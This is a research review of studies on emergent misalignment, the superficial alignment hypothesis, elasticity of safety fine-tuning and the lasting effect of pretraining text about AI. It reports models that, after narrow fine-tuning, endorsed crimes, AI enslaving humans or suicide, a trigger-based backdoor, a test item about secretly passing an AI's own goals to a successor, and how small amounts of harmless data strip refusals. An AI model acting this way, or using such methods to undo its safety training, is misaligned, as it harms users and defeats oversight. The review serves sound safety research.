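Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, extended a finding they first released as a preprint in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI production model, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended crimes, and others said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

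GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before this training and gave them 20% of the time afterwards. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected a small set of questions and used another language model to judge the answers, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

The control experiments are more informative than the rates. The effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. In the latter case the model was trained on identical responses, but its behaviour elsewhere was different. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent a response implies. A third group of models, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but didn't become broadly malicious, while the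 insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. When they varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000, misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

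In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as models fitted the bad data more closely (that is, as training loss fell). They tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no clear case.

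### A hundred examples to undo it

Reversing the change took much less data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work by Wang and colleagues, reports that 30 training steps on secure code, or 120 examples, brought the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment. The full paper gives slightly different counts, up to 200 examples. Training on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5% after 35 steps.

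The recovery was less complete than these figures suggest. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

The 120 examples also don't show how much data it takes to align a model. GPT-4o had already gone through OpenAI's full post-training, and fine-tuning on insecure code had evidently left much of its effect easy to recover. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 10,000 transcripts of good conduct, its misaligned behaviour fell only modestly.

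### The case for selection

Insecure code contains no information about Nazis or bank robbery, so the content of the malicious answers must have come from earlier training. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious persona because doing so makes the code more probable, which lowers the training loss. This also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely.

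A small calculation shows why this would be cheap. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is a mixture of a good assistant and a malicious one, with odds of a million to one in favour of the good one. Suppose also that the malicious one is twice as likely to write each insecure response. If training followed Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the malicious assistant after $n$ examples would be

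$$10^{-6} \times 2^n$$

and 20 examples would make the two about equally likely. Building a malicious character from nothing would take data that covered its conduct in many domains.

Only 120 good examples were enough to cancel 6,000 bad ones, though the same rule, taken literally, would require thousands. In gradient descent, the error signal is bounded and shrinks as the model fits the data, so the first good examples change the model much more than the later bad ones do. This may partly explain why so few were enough.

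Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. They trained it on the base model's activations and compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They then took the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the model by adding each one to its activations. Adding one feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

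*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

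Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written response, so the training probably drew on something the model already had.

### What the persona account leaves out

An autoencoder trained on the base model represents every later change using features the base model already had, so it is good at finding existing tendencies but poor at revealing new ones. Successful steering with one of these features shows that it can cause the behaviour, but fine-tuning may also have made other changes.

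The misaligned models also differed from one another. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Fine-tuning may therefore have combined several existing tendencies in new proportions rather than bringing out a single existing malicious persona.

Some of the effect seems to come from weakening good behaviour the model had already learned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning weakened certain features and that reactivating some of them realigned the models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to bring out a villainous persona, so they may have caused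 misalignment by weakening the model's earlier training as an assistant.

That can't be the whole explanation, because base models also become misaligned, and they have no assistant training to lose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, and it gave more misaligned answers than the post-trained version. However, they had to embed the questions in the code of a web application, which makes it harder to tell misaligned answers from bad code.

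Pretraining also doesn't determine how broadly a model generalizes from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn only the narrow task, although the general solution is more stable and efficient. An Alignment Forum post on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes training models on bad medical advice while penalizing changes in their behaviour outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Broad misalignment is therefore a default that a different training objective can avoid.

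### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The selection reading is older than emergent misalignment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

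Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Recognizing a disguised request is closer to a skill than refusing politely, which may be a matter of style. The result also lacks a baseline, since a model trained on only the other 987 examples might have answered many of the 30 prompts safely.

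In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that Llama 3 8B's formatting errors in mathematics mostly disappeared after about 100 fine-tuning examples, but its reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They also compared two models trained on 1,000 examples each. The model trained on maths problems solved 46.5% of a test set and the one trained on the LIMA data solved 14.7%, but a language-model judge preferred the LIMA model's answers 84% of the time. An evaluation that rewards tone could overrate safety training in the same way.

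Part of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program that makes a model with weights $\theta$ reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

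The program $P$ can use the model and may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of added weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program gives an upper bound. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be complex without the model.

On school maths problems, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 30% unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That program is about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph, which is far too small to contain the ability to do arithmetic, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining. Reaching the best possible score required much longer programs, from millions of bits for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to tens of billions for another small model. This fits the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more data.

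Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, and suggest applying the measure to unsafe capabilities. A short program for an unsafe capability would show only that the behaviour is easy to elicit. Many other behaviours may be just as easy to elicit, and post-training still determines which of them users see.

### Removed or wrapped

If fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, the behaviour it suppresses should still be in the model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers they had trained to count letters. They fine-tuned a model to count the letter b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

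The models appear to have learned this shortcut. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change like this that leaves the underlying capability intact. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, it could count a's again and got worse at the new task. In a related set-up, however, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed the underlying computation.

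They ran a more realistic test on models that write simple children's stories. After pretraining on stories that included plot twists, they fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and four of the six fine-tuned models:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
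|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomization, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomization, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |

The two models trained only on data with twists filtered out still produced many twists, so they had less to relearn. The fairer comparison is between the control and the two models that also went through randomization, because all three started at 12%. The fine-tuned models relearned faster than the control, which suggests that some of the capability had survived. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps would be two to four stories.

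In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for a similar separation in six larger open models. He compared each model's answers with probes that read the same information from its activations. The probes classified statements containing a negation as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly until post-training repaired their answers. The probes also did well at identifying whether a human or an AI had written a German text, but on this task post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

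Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, and it rated human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. A probe trained on news in the base model made the same mistake. A small training signal had thus set the direction of the answers, while the base model's representation determined how the training generalised to other texts. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the change in authorship judgments depended on weights in the early layers, not just those at the end of the network.

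### Does the starting model predict the result?

If fine-tuning only brought out tendencies a model already had, pretrained and misaligned models should do badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 models on 1,414 ordinary questions and 320 questions about harm. The correlation between the pretrained and misaligned models' harmlessness scores averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned ones.

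Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted more. A linear model trained on them explained 20–50% of the variation in later scores, whether they came from the pretrained model or its post-trained version. This is weaker evidence for an existing tendency than it may seem, because activations also encode a question's topic. Questions about medicines, for instance, might get worse answers after any training on bad advice, even if the original model had no tendency to answer them badly. The data also mattered, since different bad datasets gave the same starting model different patterns of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tested only LoRA and analysed one layer at a time.

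Narrow fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models trained on narrow data, including false facts and bad advice. Researchers compared each model's activations with the original model's on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated. Adding this difference to the models' activations made the models write about cakes or risky investments in reply to unrelated prompts.

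The paper attributes these traces to overfitting on data with a single theme. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of them, though it sometimes also weakened what the model was meant to learn. The paper warns that narrowly trained models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for models given broad chat training. The similarity of the examples may also partly explain why 6,000 of them change a model so easily.

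### Selection, construction and safety

Removing the supposed source from the pretraining data would be a better test than finding a matching feature. Researchers could pretrain two models, leaving stories about villains and sarcastic bad advice out of one model's data, and then fine-tune both on insecure code. If the filtered model became just as malicious, just as quickly, fine-tuning must have built the tendency from other material. If it learned to write insecure code but stayed polite elsewhere, selection would be the better explanation. Jain's control model follows this design on a small scale. Filtering a full pretraining corpus would be hard, since a model can also learn about malice from history and news.

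Whether fine-tuning selects existing tendencies or creates new ones may be a matter of degree. Pretraining clearly supplies the content of emergent misalignment, but the evidence that it supplies a complete malicious character is weaker. In either case, GPT-4o went from 0% misaligned answers to 20% and back to 0% without any change to its pretraining. Post-training can therefore change what a model does even if it only selects among existing tendencies.

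Whether training selected an existing refusal behaviour or constructed a new one makes no difference to someone using a fixed model that refuses whenever it should. It matters when someone can modify the weights, because a capability that was suppressed but not removed may return after little further training. It also matters for untested prompts. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so good answers to ordinary questions don't show that training has changed the behaviour reliably.

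Even developers with full control of post-training can't rely on it to change behaviour as they intend. For internal evaluations, OpenAI used a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and had been trained to answer every request. Wang and colleagues found that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse. Wang and colleagues think the training to answer every request probably caused the behaviour. Post-training evidently didn't have its intended effect, but the failure alone doesn't show how much pretraining contributed.

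## Do fine-tuned models drift back towards their pretraining?

If fine-tuning only suppresses a behaviour, further training may bring it back. Later training often does weaken a model's safety, sometimes after as few as 100 harmless examples. Experiments confirm that fine-tuned behaviour is easy to reverse. The content of the later data and the strength of the later training explain more of the results than the influence of pretraining does. There is little evidence that models drift back towards their pretraining because its corpus is far larger than any safety dataset.

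### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They divide it into resistance, where a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, where a fine-tuned model returns quickly towards that behaviour when trained on opposing data.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A text the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Suppose one model has to compress a million pretraining documents, a thousand alignment documents and a little new data. Adding one bit to the code of every pretraining document would lengthen the total by a million bits, while doing the same for every alignment document would lengthen it by only a thousand. The total is therefore shortest if fitting the new data mostly lengthens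 the codes of the alignment documents.

The theorem puts this in terms of two ratios. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and $l$ the size of the new data divided by the size of the alignment data. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, then for large $k$ and small $l$

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

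where $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. With a thousand times as much pretraining data, the compression of the alignment data changes roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the model trains on all three datasets at once, that the datasets are independent, and that the probabilities of their texts follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the distribution as the main limitation of the theory, but joint training is a bigger departure from practice. Models train on these datasets in sequence, so once fine-tuning starts, the pretraining text is no longer part of the loss and can influence the model only through the weights that pretraining produced.

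Joint training would also produce little alignment in the first place. If the data contained a million documents in which a request was granted and a thousand in which it was refused, the best-fitting model would refuse about 0.1% of the time, by the same calculation as in the earlier example of 90 helpful answers and 10 refusals.

The theorem also shows only which dataset's compression changes faster, not that the model moves towards its pretraining. Even the sign of the change is unclear, because the paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the code length. By that definition, the increase in the theorem would mean that the alignment data compress better, but the paper treats an increase as a loss. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

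### Training back and training forward

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, saved the model after each part, and had the saved models answer new prompts. They then trained a later model on an earlier model's answers (going back) and the earlier model on the later one's answers (going forward). They compared the training losses in the two directions. They used three Llama models and three datasets, which were Alpaca, TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions), and safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions.

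The loss was lower going back than going forward in all 27 comparisons. For instance, between the first and third saved versions of Llama2-7B on Alpaca, it was 0.167 going back and 0.235 going forward. On the safety data, though, the gap was below 0.01 in six of the nine comparisons.

This test doesn't use the pretrained model itself, since even the earliest saved model had already trained on a third of the data. A simpler explanation is that the later model was recently at the earlier model's stage of training and has seen all the same data, whereas the earlier model has never seen the rest.

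The two directions also use different target texts, and the lowest achievable loss may differ between them. If the earlier model's answers are more predictable, they will give a lower loss whichever model trains on them. Subtracting the loss that each set of answers has under the model that wrote it could correct for this.

### Reversal under opposing data

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the model continued IMDb film reviews, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that were positive. In the other, the model answered BeaverTails questions, and a scoring model rated the safety of the answers. For both Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, models with more positive training scored higher at first, declined faster under the first negative examples and ended up scoring lower.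 The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound and the slow decline to resistance, as the model approaches its pretrained behaviour.

The first decline was faster in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama checkpoints after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens). On the film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative training used DPO, and when the negative examples came before the positive ones.

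Negative examples train the model away from what it has just learned, so a quick decline could happen without any pull from pretraining. Larger and longer-trained models may learn new data faster in either direction. The slowdown is also unsurprising, because the error signal shrinks as a model fits its data, and a model that writes only negative reviews can't become more negative. Changing the content of the pretraining data would test its influence better than changing the amount.

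It is harder to explain why the models with the most positive training ended up worst. Perhaps 10,000 positive reviews also teach a model to write film reviews, so later training only has to change the sentiment. If so, the later decline should be just as fast in a model first trained on 10,000 mixed reviews.

### A driving force and a rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the training rule itself. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, meaning one that meets some standard such as safety. In the simplest case, where answers have one token and each token's logit changes independently, a training step changes $S$ by

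$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\,\big(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}}\big)$$

$$F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i q_i (a_i - b_i), \qquad F_{\text{rebound}} = -S \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S) \sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the frequency of answer $i$ in the training data. The model gives that answer with probability $a_i$ when its answer is aligned, and $b_i$ when it isn't. The error signal splits into the driving force and the rebound force. The driving force is positive if the training data look more like the model's aligned answers than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on what the model already does.

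The rebound is stronger when the model concentrates its aligned answers on a few wordings. For example, a model might refuse 90% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among ten harmful answers. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If it chooses evenly among ten wordings for its refusals, the force is only $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$.

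Despite the force's name, its formula has no term for pretraining. With one safe answer and one unsafe answer, the force equals $1 - 2S$, so it pulls towards an even split whatever the pretrained model did. If the training data match what the model would have written anyway, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't change on average.

Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces in large models, so they checked whether behaviour changed as the theory predicts. They lightly instruction-tuned base models on Alpaca, then fine-tuned them on safe answers, and finally on unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safe stage had lasted. Emergent misalignment was just as unstable. Models recovered from it after a few steps on good answers, so the rebound doesn't specifically favour harmful behaviour.

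In another test, models that had learned to refuse in one fixed wording lost their safety faster than models that had learned refusals in ten styles, even when compared from the same starting level of safety. This also happened when the later data were Alpaca instructions, which are unrelated to safety. But the models had already trained on Alpaca in the first round, and its examples teach a model to answer requests rather than refuse them, so the models may have been returning to that earlier fine-tuning rather than to their pretraining.

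In a third stage of training, Huang and colleagues selected models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level during the unsafe stage, usually to within half a percentage point, and trained them on the safe answers again. Models that had spent longer in the original safe stage relearned faster, which is evidence against a simple return to their starting state.

The models' probabilities also showed traces of the earlier training. In one series of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 for the base model. After 128 steps of safe training and a full reversal of behaviour, it was −1.152, and after 1,024 steps and a reversal, it was −1.041. The models therefore behaved as they had at the start but hadn't returned to their original state. Recent training makes it easier to go back to safe behaviour as well as to unsafe behaviour. Emergent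 misalignment likewise came back faster in repaired models that had trained on bad data for longer.

### What harmless data do

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models for five epochs on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, then gave them harmful prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both as released and after extra safety training, along with its score on the knowledge test MMLU.

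| Starting model | Unsafe answers before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |

Full fine-tuning removed most of Llama's refusals, but the result doesn't look like a return to pretraining. Most of the knowledge that MMLU tests comes from pretraining, and Llama's scores fell by 14 to 16 points. After 5,000 examples they were between 28% and 31%, and guessing would give 25%. Llama was losing what it had learned in pretraining along with its safety training, possibly because the learning rate was too high for full fine-tuning. General damage is a weaker explanation for the change in Qwen2.5-7B, whose unsafe answers rose from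 7% to 64% while its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points.

These results also conflict with the finding that more thorough alignment leads to faster collapse. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, models with 10,000 extra safety examples gave fewer unsafe answers than models with 256. This was true for both Llama and Qwen, and with both Alpaca and Dolly, another public instruction dataset.

Restoring safety took even less data than removing it. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. For the Llama model with the most safety training, starting the response with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training, so most of the model's ability to refuse had evidently survived.

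Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly disturbs the last layers, which turn the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more.

### Examples with large gradients

Some harmless examples damage safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked Dolly's 15,000 examples by the size of the gradient each produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, the 3,000 closest to the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. They used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions.

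| Model | Training examples | Unsafe answers | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
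| Llama-3.1-8B | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, the two models gave unsafe answers 2.1% and 3.2% of the time. The models trained on large-gradient examples ended up closest to their pretrained versions, which is the most direct evidence that some fine-tuning moves a model towards its pretraining. But Llama was still much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

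The content of these examples suggests a more ordinary cause than a pull from the pretraining corpus. The answers with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with about 55 for those near the median gradient, and many came from classification tasks or questions about a given text. The aligned model would have written more, so it assigned the short answers low probability. Training on brief human-written answers could make its style more like ordinary text. The opening tokens also account for more of the loss in a short answer, and they largely determine whether a model refuses.

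Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In parts of the final layer, large gradients were slightly more similar to this direction than medium ones were (0.119 versus 0.104 in one part of a Qwen model). They take this as preliminary support for elasticity. But gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so by the paper's definitions, a positive similarity means training moves those weights away from their pretrained values.

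Whatever the cause, leaving out the examples with large gradients reduced unsafe answers. The researchers fine-tuned models with LoRA on four tasks in sequence and averaged the rate of unsafe answers over the four stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random fifth of it and 10.2% with a fifth selected for medium gradients. Clipping the gradients reduced the rate only to 31.2%, so the size of the updates can't be the whole problem. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate further, to 8.4%, but the average task score fell by 0.8 points.

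Selecting examples carefully may not be enough to preserve safety when the training is more aggressive. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples that earlier selection methods rated least likely to damage safety. After full fine-tuning on them, Llama still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful prompts.

### When safety training persisted

Later training did much less damage in a study of agents, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). The study used ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug without saying by how much, and a safe agent would check the records or ask. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters initially did poorly on safety because they tended to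 act at the first opportunity.

Plaut trained each model for safety with DPO and LoRA, then for helpfulness in the same way, and tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on. The share of the safety gain that survived is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S, H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ stands for a model trained only for safety, $H$ for one trained only for helpfulness, and $S, H$ for one trained for safety first and helpfulness second. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did no harm to safety. A value of 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training.

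Safety persistence averaged 0.84 at both settings of $\beta$ that Plaut tried, and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 between models. When safety training came second, helpfulness persistence averaged only 0.11 and 0.04 at the two settings, so safety training removed nearly all of the earlier helpfulness gain. If models tend to return to their older behavior, helpfulness should have persisted more than safety, because acting at once was the older behavior and caution was the new one. Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, but considers it unlikely.

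Plaut presents the result as a finding about a different setting, not a contradiction of the work on chat models. Several differences could explain it, and the most important is probably which behaviour the later training favoured. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated with safety scores ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the helpfulness pairs didn't systematically favour unsafe actions. By contrast, the unsafe answers in BeaverTails directly contradict safety training, and ordinary instruction data teach a model to start answering straight away.

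The safe behaviour also differed between chat models and agents. A chat model that refuses a request doesn't help with it, so helpfulness training discourages refusal. An agent that points out what is missing and offers clear options typically scores 3 out of 3 for safety and still scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training discourages its caution less.

The training method may also have preserved the models' safety. In the second stage, DPO discouraged large departures from the safety-trained model by measuring change against it, while SFT has no such reference. Plaut replies that the safety stage had the same kind of restraint and still changed the models much more. LoRA probably helped too, but it seems mainly to delay the damage. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 2.4% of the released Llama model's answers were unsafe after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, and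 44.8% were unsafe after training on 5,000.

Training Plaut's safety-trained agents on pairs in which the unsafe action is labelled as preferred would help to separate these explanations. If the agents became much less safe, the content of the data would be the likely cause. Ji and colleagues' film-review experiment already suggests this, since DPO quickly reversed the earlier training when negative reviews were labelled as preferred.

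## Does pretraining data still matter after identical safety training?

Ji and colleagues varied how much text their models had seen in pretraining. A more direct experiment varies what the text contains, gives every model the same safety training and compares the results. Several teams have now done this and found that the pretraining data still affects the models after safety training. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test, and none of the experiments shows that post-training can't remove it.

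### Four models with the same post-training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that web text about AI, from safety research to stories about murderous robots, teaches a model how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Only the text about AI differed:

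- one model trained on ordinary web text;
- one trained on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most mentions of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents;
- one trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens;
- one trained on ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well.

All four then went through the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's recipe but left out reinforcement learning. They were trained with SFT on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The paper reports 26,000 safety pairs in the DPO data and 150,000 safety examples in the SFT data, although its breakdown of the SFT examples adds up to about 110,000.

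The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the worse action. The table gives the rates on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios were also used as plots for the synthetic documents. After post-training, the researchers tested the models with different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation.

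| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "You are an AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Before post-training, the ordinary model and the one with well-behaved AIs were 35.5 points apart. With no system prompt, post-training reduced that to 21.7 points, so the share of the gap that closed is

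$$1 - \frac{34.9 - 13.2}{44.7 - 9.2} \approx 39\%$$

The same calculation gives 19% with the "AI assistant" prompt, which is the closest to the wording used before post-training, and 32% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the share of the gap that closed ranged from 13% to 42%. Most of the difference therefore remained. Part of the narrowing came from the better model getting worse. With no system prompt, its rate rose by 4 points while the ordinary model's fell by about 10.

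The model pretrained on text about misbehaving AIs was the worst of the four before post-training but clearly better than the ordinary model afterwards, so the effects of pretraining don't simply persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, pretraining still affected the result, but a developer couldn't have predicted the direction from the base model's behaviour.

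### Late data and later training

Adding the synthetic documents only after midtraining worked almost as well as including them throughout training. In another version, Tice and colleagues took the ordinary model after midtraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.9%, then rose to 15.2% after post-training. The model trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens, spread throughout its training, ended at 13.2%.

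The same late training with misbehaving AIs raised the rate to 73.5%. Post-training lowered it to 45.7%, still about 11 points above the ordinary model, so this time the harmful effect persisted.

These late versions make it harder to attribute the effect to pretraining itself. Training on a billion tokens of documents just before SFT is much like the synthetic document fine-tuning that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs, and the SFT stage was about four times as long. One reader of an early draft guessed that the documents' content mattered more than their position in training, and proposed giving the same documents to a normally pretrained model. The late versions largely support this guess, but they don't show whether the documents would work equally well after post-training.

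Tice and colleagues also looked for the rebound that elasticity predicts. They trained the finished models on 728 million more tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. The early draft reported a clear return towards the earlier rates, but this disappeared when the team used more data.

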